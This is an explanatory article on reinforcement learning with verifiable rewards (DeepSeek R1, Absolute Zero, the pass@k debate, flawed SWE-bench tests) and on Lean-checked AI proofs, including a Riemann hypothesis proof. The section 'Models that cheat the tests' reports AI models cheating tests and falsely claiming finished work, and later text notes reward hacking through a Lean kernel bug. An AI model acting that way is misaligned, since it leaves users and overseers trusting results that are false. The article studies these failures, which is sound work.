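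An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the first, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. AlphaZero's value estimate v has a similar role. Guo and colleagues consider this prediction especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later retract what it wrote at the start. They use the group average as the baseline instead, so they don't need the second network.

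R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 percent, well above the average human competitor's score. The model's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly went back over its own reasoning and tried alternatives, although nobody had shown it examples of this.

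The training still relied heavily on material from people. The data for reasoning included 26,000 mathematics questions with answers, 17,000 competitive programming problems, 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, a gap that formal proof checkers can fill. They had no official tests for 7,655 problems from two programming contest sites, so they used an earlier DeepSeek model to write programs that generated tests. They discarded tests that gave the wrong result on solutions known to be correct, and kept ones that exposed faults in solutions known to be wrong. The tests could still miss a fault that appeared in none of those solutions.

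R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To produce R1, DeepSeek added example conversations, further rounds of training and, near the end, reward models for helpfulness and safety. These stages affected scores on AIME and ArenaHard differently. AIME has an answer key, while GPT-4 judges the answers on ArenaHard, a set of open-ended requests.

| Point in training | AIME 2024 | ArenaHard |
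|---|---|---|
| Before the main round of reasoning training | 59.0% | 77.0% |
| After it | 74.0% | 73.2% |
| Before the final round, which added reward models | 78.1% | 75.6% |
| After it | 79.8% | 92.3% |

Training on checkable answers raised the score on the benchmark with an answer key, but not the score that depends on a judge's preferences. The 17-point gain on ArenaHard in the final round is harder to interpret because DeepSeek's own model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the preferences for the helpfulness reward model, using ArenaHard's prompt format. R1 may therefore have learned in part to produce answers that model judges prefer, as one would expect in a closed evaluation chain. Guo and colleagues avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because models learn to exploit them in long training runs. For the same reason, they used the preference rewards for only the last 400 of the final round's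 1,700 steps.

### How much a verdict can teach

A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit, and it carries that much only when half of all attempts pass. If 1 percent pass, the average is

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits.

When a model solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts, a pass gives 6.6 bits of information and a failure gives about 0.014 bits. The group formula, which compares each answer's reward with the group's average, makes it even harder to learn from such problems. At this pass rate, 85 percent of groups of 16 answers contain no correct answer. All the rewards in such a group are the same, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from the question. At a pass rate of 10 percent, only 19 percent of groups contain no correct answer. Developers therefore need problems that the model can already solve occasionally.

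R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers in training. The verdicts on those answers could carry at most 5.3 million bits, or 0.67 megabytes, while the model has 671 billion parameters. The questions also carry information, and a learner with limited computing power can gain more from a computation than Shannon's measure suggests, as AlphaZero did. Still, the verdicts themselves are unlikely to have supplied much of R1-Zero's knowledge of mathematics.

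All of this assumes that the tests' verdicts are right. Suppose again that 1 percent of a model's programs are correct, and that the tests accept every correct program and 5 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 programs, the tests accept all 100 correct ones and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only about 17 percent of the 595 accepted programs are correct. Aksu's odds rule gives the same answer, since passing the tests multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 20, from 1:99 to 20:99.

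On easier tasks, where half of the programs were correct, 95 percent of those accepted by the same tests would be correct. False acceptances matter most on tasks that a model rarely solves, which are also the tasks developers most want to train on. To make 90 percent of accepted programs correct at a 1 percent success rate, the tests could accept only about one wrong program in 900. Adding a second set of tests with the same error rate would raise the correct share of accepted programs from 17 to 80 percent if the two sets' errors were independent. It would help much less if the same programmer wrote both sets and overlooked the same case.

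In training, a wrong program that passes the tests gets the same reward as a correct one. In this example, five of every six programs that the update makes more likely are wrong.

### Absolute Zero: tasks that the model sets itself

DeepSeek's method still needs a large collection of problems with answers or tests. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has one language model write its own problems and solve them, while a Python interpreter checks its work. Each problem involves a program p, an input i and the output o that p returns. The model sees part of this triple and has to work out the rest.

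In deduction, the simplest type of task, the model gets a program and an input and predicts the output. In abduction, it gets the program and the output and looks for an input that produces that output. The interpreter runs the program on the model's answer, and any input that works counts as correct, even if it differs from the proposer's. In induction, the model gets a short description and half of a list of input–output pairs, and must write a program that also works on the hidden half.

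The interpreter first screens each proposed task. The program must run without an error, avoid a list of potentially harmful software packages, and return the same output twice. Comparing two outputs takes little computation but can miss randomness, because a program that picked one of two values at random would pass half the time.

Zhao and colleagues have the model attempt each new task several times and reward the proposer based on the success rate s. The reward is 1 − s if s is strictly between 0 and 1, and 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails. A task solved in half the attempts gives a reward of 0.5, and one solved once in eight attempts gives 0.875. The formula therefore gives the highest rewards for tasks that are only just solvable, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

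The only starting example was a program that returns its input unchanged. From there, a seven-billion-parameter coding model from the Qwen family improved as follows, in average percentage scores on human-written benchmarks:

| Model | Human-written training problems in this stage | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | – | 56.6 | 23.9 |
| The same model after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 |
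| Best earlier model of this size and kind | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 |

Averaged over both fields, the self-taught model led by 1.8 points. Larger models also gained more, from 5.7 points with three billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion. The smallest model seemed to level off on tasks like those it trained on, while the larger ones kept improving. These results are more encouraging than those of Liu and colleagues' programming experiments, where self-play stalled, though the two groups measured different things.

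The 15-point gain in mathematics is the surprising result, since the model had trained only on short Python programs. This may be partly because a raw pretrained model's test scores understate its ability. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, which never went through this self-play, scores 37.0 on the same mathematics tests. The gain was much smaller on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, whose overall score rose from 16.0 to 19.2, while a method that used human-written problems raised it to 20.5. "Zero data" describes only this last stage of training. Each model had already been pretrained on a large amount of human text and code, and people had designed the three task types and the rewards.

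### New ability, or existing answers made likelier

The best-known challenge to this kind of training came from a group that included some of the same researchers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it better at producing solutions it could already find. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

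The number of attempts allowed per problem, k, can change which model scores higher. Suppose a model solves problem A in 10 percent of its attempts and problem B in 2 percent. After training, it solves A in 90 percent of attempts and never solves B. Its average score on a single attempt, pass@1, has risen from 6 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained one will solve only A.

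Yue and colleagues found this crossover in every model family and benchmark they tried, across mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but their base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version at k = 128. When they trained a model themselves on 2,000 competition problems, pass@1 on those problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 steadily fell. On AIME 2024, a base model could solve almost all the problems that its trained version could.

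A model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right number by luck. To test for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, excluding one unclear case. Lucky guesses are even less likely in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests, and the curves crossed there as well. Yue and colleagues also report that base models assign a high probability to the trained models' answers, but they tested this on only two problems.

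The group formula may explain the pattern. The model learns only from its own answers. If all its answers to a problem fail, that problem contributes nothing, but updates from other problems still change the model and may make a rare correct solution even rarer. AlphaZero avoided this limitation because its search found better moves for the network to learn from. Distillation also supplies outside examples by training a smaller model on solutions written by a stronger one, which contain far more information than a pass or a fail. Yue and colleagues found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k they plotted.

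Guo and colleagues' account of R1 fits this reading fairly well. They say pretrained models already have substantial potential for reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power unlock it. They also note that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

It is still disputed whether this is a limit of the method or of the training runs that Yue and colleagues examined. None of their models had more than 32 billion parameters, and one of the coding models had trained for 832 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400. When they raised the number of answers per question from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher in the end. They leave open whether much larger runs would change the result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning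 Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the opposite claim for training that follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks. This is plausible in principle, because a problem with no correct answers in a group of 16 teaches the model nothing at first but may start to produce mixed groups once the model has learned from easier problems.

For now, the pass@k results are good evidence that typical 2025 training runs on small open models mostly raised the probability of answers the models could already produce, but weak evidence about what longer runs on larger models can do.

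The dispute also matters less in practice, because somebody has to pick the right answer out of the k attempts. Suppose a base model writes 256 programs, of which 1 percent are correct, and a user runs the tests from the earlier example on them. About 15 programs pass, but only two or three are correct. Without better tests, the user cannot tell which ones, and would gain a lot from a model that is usually right the first time.

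### When the tests are wrong

Programmers write tests for their own purposes, which may not match the task a model receives. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects and pairs each with the code change that resolved it. A model gets the report and the code as it was before the change, but not the tests used to grade it. It passes if its change makes certain failing tests pass and breaks none of the others.

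OpenAI knew that some of these tasks were faulty. In 2024 it had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, which it published as SWE-bench Verified. The new set became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a second audit, of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4 percent).

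In 49 of these, the tests required details that the task description didn't mention. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests try to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never names, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests covered functionality that the description left out. In one case, the original code change fixed three separate problems and its tests checked all three, but the description mentioned only one.

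The 59.4 percent applies only to the tasks OpenAI examined, which were ones that a strong model often failed. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 percent of all 500, and this is a minimum, since nobody re-examined the rest. If no legitimate answer could pass those 82, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6 percent, and the best published score had already reached 80.9 percent.

Some models had also seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, its reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced a parameter the tests required but the task didn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions word for word. In such cases, the tests correctly show that the code works, but passing them is weak evidence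 that the model could fix an unfamiliar bug.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents with access to the code investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task.

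| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed in depth | 138 | 286 |
| How OpenAI chose them | o3 often failed them | an automated filter flagged them |
| Tasks judged faulty | 82 | 200 (agents and researcher), 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

Models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The top score means the best model passed about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks were sound by the lower count of faulty tasks, and 482 by the higher. The model must have passed at least 56 faulty tasks, and possibly more than 100. On those tasks, it may have guessed unstated requirements, remembered solutions or submitted incomplete fixes that the tests didn't catch.

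The two reviews differed most over false acceptances, where incomplete fixes of this kind pass the tests. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 percent for the agents. Weak tests are probably harder to find in general than tests that reject good solutions, because a bad solution that passes leaves no error message to investigate.

OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests for its models' failures, but the examples it published are specific enough for others to check. Epoch AI, an independent research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

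Training tasks can have the same kinds of fault. DeepSeek also took its bug-fixing tasks from GitHub, the site that hosts these projects, and used unit tests to judge each repair. If a test is too strict, a correct repair gets a negative advantage and the model becomes less likely to produce it, while a test that is too weak makes an incomplete repair more likely. OpenAI's error rates don't carry over to DeepSeek's data, but they show how many faults can remain after three experts review every task.

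### Models that cheat the tests

The wrong programs discussed so far were genuine attempts at the task that happened to pass the tests. A model can also learn to hack the reward by aiming to pass the tests instead of doing the task. A simple way to look for this is to give the model impossible tasks. Experimenters construct these tasks to have no legitimate solution, so they know in advance that the model should report failure and that any pass is a false acceptance.

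*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites two figures from developers' reports on their 2026 models. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29 percent of samples. The first figure counts attempts to defeat a test and the second counts false statements about the result, so they can't be used to compare the models' honesty. Neither figure measures how often such behaviour happens on ordinary work, where an honest solution is available. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, think it gets worse as tasks get harder.

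The training method gives a reason to expect this. If a task is too hard for the model, its honest attempts all score zero. If one answer in a group of 16 then passes the tests by cheating, only that answer has a positive advantage, the +3.87 of the earlier example. The formula rewards a rare successful cheat as strongly as a rare correct solution, because both pass the tests. Faulty tests make this worse, because a task whose tests reject every reasonable solution is in effect an impossible task that nobody has labelled as one.

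The update also affects the whole answer, including the reasoning before the part the computer checked. When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on tasks it had generated itself, it occasionally wrote reasoning that they found concerning and called an "uh-oh moment", and they recommend work on safer training. The interpreter could not penalise this reasoning, and if the output that followed was correct, training made the reasoning more likely too.

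Developers can fix a test when they notice a model exploiting it, but the cheats they haven't noticed remain. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that training a model for human reviewers' approval concentrates its remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Fixing one weakness in KataGo's play also left another open. Hidden tests and tests written by independent authors make cheating harder, but someone still has to read a sample of the programs that passed.

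## The Riemann hypothesis proof checked by Lean

Unlike program tests, which cover only some inputs, a mathematical proof covers every case, but somebody has to check it, which can take years. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson presented a proof of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that no way of stacking spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, twelve referees reviewed the proof for four years and ended up 99 percent sure it was correct. Hales decided to have a computer check the proof, a project that ran from 2003 to 2014.

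Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, just as it can check the result of a chess game. Leonardo de Moura began developing Lean at Microsoft in 2013. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. Nobody, including Alpöge, had read it from beginning to end. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library announced that they had full confidence in the proof.

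### How Lean checks a proof

In programming, every value has a type. The type of 7 is "whole number" and the type of "seven" is "text", and a compiler can reject a program that tries to divide one by the other. Lean extends this idea to mathematics by treating each statement as a type and a proof of the statement as a value, or term, of that type. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* calls this principle the Curry–Howard correspondence. A proof of "p and q" is a pair containing a proof of p and a proof of q. A proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q.

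Here is a complete theorem, adapted from an example in Kris Yotam's wiki's *Lean (proof assistant)*:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) :
    p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The top line names the theorem and introduces p and q as arbitrary statements. The middle line is the claim that if "p and q" holds, so does "q and p". The bottom line is the proof, a function that takes a proof h of "p and q" and returns its two halves in reverse order. To check it, Lean works out the type of each part. The right half of h proves q and the left half proves p, so the new pair proves "q and p", which matches the claim. If the function returned the halves in their original order, the pair would prove "p and q", and Lean would report an error.

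For long proofs, authors instead use tactics, short commands that generate proof terms. A large program called the elaborator expands these commands into full detail, and a much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the result. Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. As long as the kernel is correct, neither a buggy tactic nor an AI system that writes nonsense can get a false theorem accepted.

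The kernel's rules come with three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second makes two objects equal once a definition has declared them equivalent. The third, the axiom of choice, picks an element from any nonempty collection. Authors can add their own axioms, or write `sorry` where a proof is missing, and the file will still compile. But Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and a gap marked `sorry` appears in that list.

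Because Lean checks proofs without human help, developers can also use it to train AI systems. DeepMind did so with AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. AlphaProof adapted AlphaZero's method, with an unfinished proof in place of the board, tactics in place of moves and a proof that Lean accepts in place of a win. Far too few problems existed in Lean, so DeepMind trained a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language. The model produced many versions of each, which gave AlphaProof about 80 million formal statements to prove or disprove. Some translations were wrong but still useful for training, because Lean can check a proof of the translated statement even when it differs from the original problem.

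The translation has to be right for an actual exam, so people wrote the formal statements by hand when AlphaProof attempted the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved three of the six problems. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, bringing the total to 28 of 42 points, silver-medal level, though some problems took up to three days. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, lists the AlphaProof paper's publication in *Nature* in November 2025 among the language's milestones.

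### Seventeen million lines that nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For large enough s, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to all complex numbers except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to a given size can differ only slightly from its expected value.

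Alpöge published a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the archive. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. His note also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which many reports repeated. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he admitted three days later that the written version was a joke.

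Anthropic had already produced a Lean proof on this scale. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that in September, Claude wrote 13 million lines proving the theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had accepted Andrew Wiles's written proof of that theorem since the 1990s, but they had no accepted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the Lean files had to establish the result without one.

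Eight days before the release, according to Xataka, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask of any such proof. They were whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. Dozens of people set out to answer them. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, documents his own checks at the University of Waterloo and links to checks by others, including Andrew Sutherland at MIT.

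| Check | Problem it could expose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | Missing files, steps that don't fit together | All 175,187 modules compiled |
| List of axioms | Unproved assumptions, gaps marked `sorry` | Only the three standard axioms |
| Kernel replay | Theorems that got past the kernel during compilation | Lean's kernel accepted every module |
| Independent checkers | Bugs in Lean's own kernel | nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron accepted the proof |
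| Comparison of statements | A changed version of the hypothesis | Two tools found an exact match with Mathlib |

Lean files can run their own code while they compile, so a hostile author could try to add a theorem that the kernel never checked. A replay guards against this by sending every compiled theorem through the kernel again.

The independent checkers don't run the author's code because they read an export, a file that lists the definitions and proof terms but contains no instructions to execute. Comparator, the official tool for matching statements, generally avoids loading compiled Lean files for similar reasons. According to Reservoir, Lean's package registry, such a file goes straight into the computer's memory, where a sophisticated attacker could use it to interfere with the check. Sutherland also rebuilt the whole archive in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of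 the machine, and got an identical export. Nanoda, a checker written in the programming language Rust, took 28 minutes to check the 1,484,729 declarations that the main theorems depend on.

The Lean and Mathlib communities published their joint statement on 21 November, before all the runs had finished. Maier notes that some of the slowest were still going the next morning, including Comparator's kernel stages on the main proof. By then, Lean's kernel and four independent checkers had already accepted that proof.

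### What people had to read

None of these checks can establish that the theorem is the one mathematicians care about. In May 2025, *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced a Lean formalisation of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, with no `sorry` in it. Five minutes later, another user quoted a comment from the code that labelled its zeta function a stub, or placeholder. Lean can check a proof about a placeholder, but that proof does not establish anything about the zeros of the actual zeta function.

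Alpöge avoided this problem by using a formal statement of the hypothesis that other people had already written in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. It states that if ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no finite value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

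The statement is short, but its meaning depends on how Mathlib defines the zeta function, complex numbers and everything beneath them. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work behind these definitions and was published some twenty months before the proof appeared. Loeffler and Stoll also used the theory to prove a classical theorem of Dirichlet about prime numbers, and that proof would probably have failed if a definition had been badly wrong.

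There is now a further test of the definitions. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing Lean proof to derive Robin's inequality, which mathematicians know to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. If σ(n) is the sum of all the divisors of n, the inequality is

σ(n) < e^γ · n · log log n for every n above 5,040,

where γ is a constant, about 0.577. For example, the divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, just below the limit of roughly 39,880. A reader can check this statement without knowing what a zeta function is. If Mathlib's definition of the function had been wrong, the derivation would probably have broken down.

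Once people had approved the statement, a program still had to confirm that Alpöge's files proved exactly that statement. In a discussion among Lean users, Böving, Rute and Wieser (2025) point out that identical text in two files can mean different things, so comparing the text isn't enough. In Lean, 1/2 is a half for real numbers but 0 for whole numbers, where division rounds down.

Comparator therefore compares the output Lean produces from the text. According to ecosyste.ms, a trusted person writes a challenge file with the statement and no proof, and the author supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. The tool checks that the two statements agree in their fully expanded form, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. For the Riemann hypothesis, the community wrote a file that imports only Mathlib and used two separate tools to compare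 it with Alpöge's theorem, according to the joint statement in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026). People had to read the definitions and the challenge file, but not the 17 million lines.

### Whether one computer is marking another's homework

Lean's kernel applies fixed rules to each step of a proof, so a confident tone or a plausible-looking argument doesn't affect the result. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* raises the objection that having one computer check another's work sounds circular. It would be circular in a closed evaluation chain, but Lean's kernel hasn't learned from Claude or from human labels.

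However, kernels do have bugs. The Collatz conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar, a specialist in formal verification, posted an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture was false. The proof gave no number that failed to reach 1. IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026) reports that Kumar then found the same method could prove "False" in Lean, from which any statement follows. The kernel had skipped a check on certain parameters in nested data types. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example and reported it on 28 July, and the Lean team released a fix the same day.

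An AI system in training would receive full reward for finding such a bug. From the outside, its proof would look like any other accepted proof, so Lean's acceptance alone can't rule out reward hacking. For a famous open problem, the best defence is to check the proof with several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share the same bug.

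The independent kernels all implement the same logic, so an inconsistency in that logic would affect every one of them. Those that read the export also rely on the tool that wrote it. Con-leche and con-ron deal with part of this, because each comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Both proofs assume that ordinary set theory is consistent, as does nearly all of mathematics.

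The checking also involved AI, since Rubinstein used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to run his verification. Claude Code launched programs whose scripts and logs he has published, and several other people got the same results from their own runs, so the verification doesn't rest on Claude's opinion.

The proof could be wrong if all the checkers have undiscovered bugs at the same time, which Understanding AI gives as the only possibility, or if the Mathlib statement doesn't mean what its readers think. A mistake in the statement also seems very unlikely, since specialists have examined it and it has led to Robin's inequality.

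### The shorter proof and the Clay Institute's rules

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published two much shorter proofs of the same theorems. One has about 76,000 lines and the other, designed for readability, has about 300,000. Volunteers had already tried to trim the original by deleting code that the final theorem didn't use. They could remove only about 8 percent, and the result didn't compile, according to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Sernau instead expanded the definitions into one long, flat argument, simplified it across the old file boundaries and then repackaged it. Some parts needed entirely new arguments.

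Letting an AI system rewrite a proof that nobody understood would have been reckless without a checker to immediately catch any change that broke it. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful server, while the compact version takes an hour or two on an ordinary 12-core machine. Rubinstein ran Comparator on it with six kernels, and all six had accepted it after five hours. He ran the tool without its sandbox because his computer cluster didn't allow it, but Sutherland got the same result with the sandbox on.

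Understanding the proof is taking longer. Sernau stressed that no mathematician had read even the short version all the way through. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft explanation with the help of Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions in classical language but doesn't yet prove any of them outright. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI systems also did much of the work on these, and no independent person has fully reviewed either. By the end of November, nobody had documented a serious error in the Lean proof.

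Root.cz also covers an extension by the company Axiom Math to a wider family of zeta functions. That proof compiles, but it depends on three extra axioms, each of which is supposed to match a published theorem. Lean lists the axioms but can't confirm that they are true, so somebody still has to compare them with the theorems.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that, under the institute's rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. A Lean file alone meets none of these conditions. The rules make sense for written proofs, where errors may take years to surface. When several kernels have accepted a proof, the delay adds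 little certainty that the theorem is true, but it gives people time to work out why.

Checking a proof by reading it can be slow. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. According to Understanding AI, mathematicians are still working through it.

### When the Lean proof and the written proof differ

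Alpöge released no written proof that could differ from his Lean files. OpenAI released both a written proof and a Lean proof in September 2026, when it announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI claimed that a smooth flow can break down, or "blow up", after a finite time. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page paper was technically correct but had learned very little from it.

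Many people took the Lean proof as confirmation of the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, explain why this doesn't follow. Their simplest example is the theorem that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a deliberately wrong proof, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and then claims that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0, this factorisation gives −1, whereas p(0) is 1. Also, x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a proof with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is nonnegative because a square always is and x + 1 is too when x ≥ −1.

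Lean accepted the translated proof, and the theorem is true, but the argument the user submitted was wrong. The model had repaired it while translating it. This helps if the user only wants a proof of the theorem, but a user checking their own reasoning would be misled into thinking it was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues then found similar differences in OpenAI's own files. Lemma 8.6 of the paper bounds the solution of an equation in terms of how smooth its input is. To control m derivatives of the solution, the written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. Both proofs break the input into waves of frequency k. If m + 4 derivatives are bounded, the size of each wave falls at least as fast as |k|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. Taking m derivatives of the solution multiplies this by |k|ᵐ, and solving the equation adds up to one more factor of |k|. This leaves |k|⁻³,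 which is just enough for the sum over all two-dimensional frequencies to stay finite. The Lean proof uses a bound of |k|⁻⁴ instead, which requires the extra derivative of the input.

Lean has therefore confirmed a weaker lemma than the one in the paper. This may not matter for the main theorem, because its functions have derivatives of every order, so an additional derivative is always available. The paper's estimate for pressure in the fluid differs more substantially from the Lean version, which reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they conclude that it needs the same peer review as any other paper.

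They also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no computer can solve. This claim is about all possible texts, so a specialist can still compare one lemma with its translation. In practice, the volume of text is the bigger obstacle. In November, Axiom Math announced a formal version of the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that the company's AI agents turned about 7,654 pages into 16 million lines of Lean. The kernel can check every proof, but people still have to compare the definitions with the original pages.

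Mistranslation is also a risk in the other direction, as AI systems translate the Riemann proof from Lean code into prose. The code is almost certainly correct, but a fluent explanation could include a step that isn't in the code or doesn't follow.

Superinteressante's interview with de Moura, *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, notes that mathematicians also disagreed about whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem answers the original question, which Lean can't settle. The difficulty is greater for OpenAI's proof on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside the atomic nucleus. The committee that examined it checked the formal statement and did not claim to understand the written proof.

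Checking that statement is a substantial job. The problem requires a quantum field theory of Yang–Mills type with a mass gap, meaning that every state other than empty space has at least some fixed positive energy. A formal version has to define what counts as such a theory. If the definition required only the usual axioms of quantum field theory and a mass gap, a theory of particles that never interact would satisfy it, and physicists have had one for decades. Lean would then accept an easy proof that doesn't solve the intended problem. The committee's approval is therefore a human judgment about a definition, but this is a much smaller task than judging the proof, and the committee's members are qualified to do it.

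Some of the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean proofs, but many did not, and OpenAI warned that those could contain errors. Mehta counts 719 manuscripts in the release, while Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. OpenAI has since withdrawn some manuscripts and revised others. A reader who finds a Lean proof can start with its statement and its axioms. Without one, someone has to read the argument to find out whether it works, and a company can now produce such arguments much faster than referees can read them.

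### Proofs about how an AI system behaves

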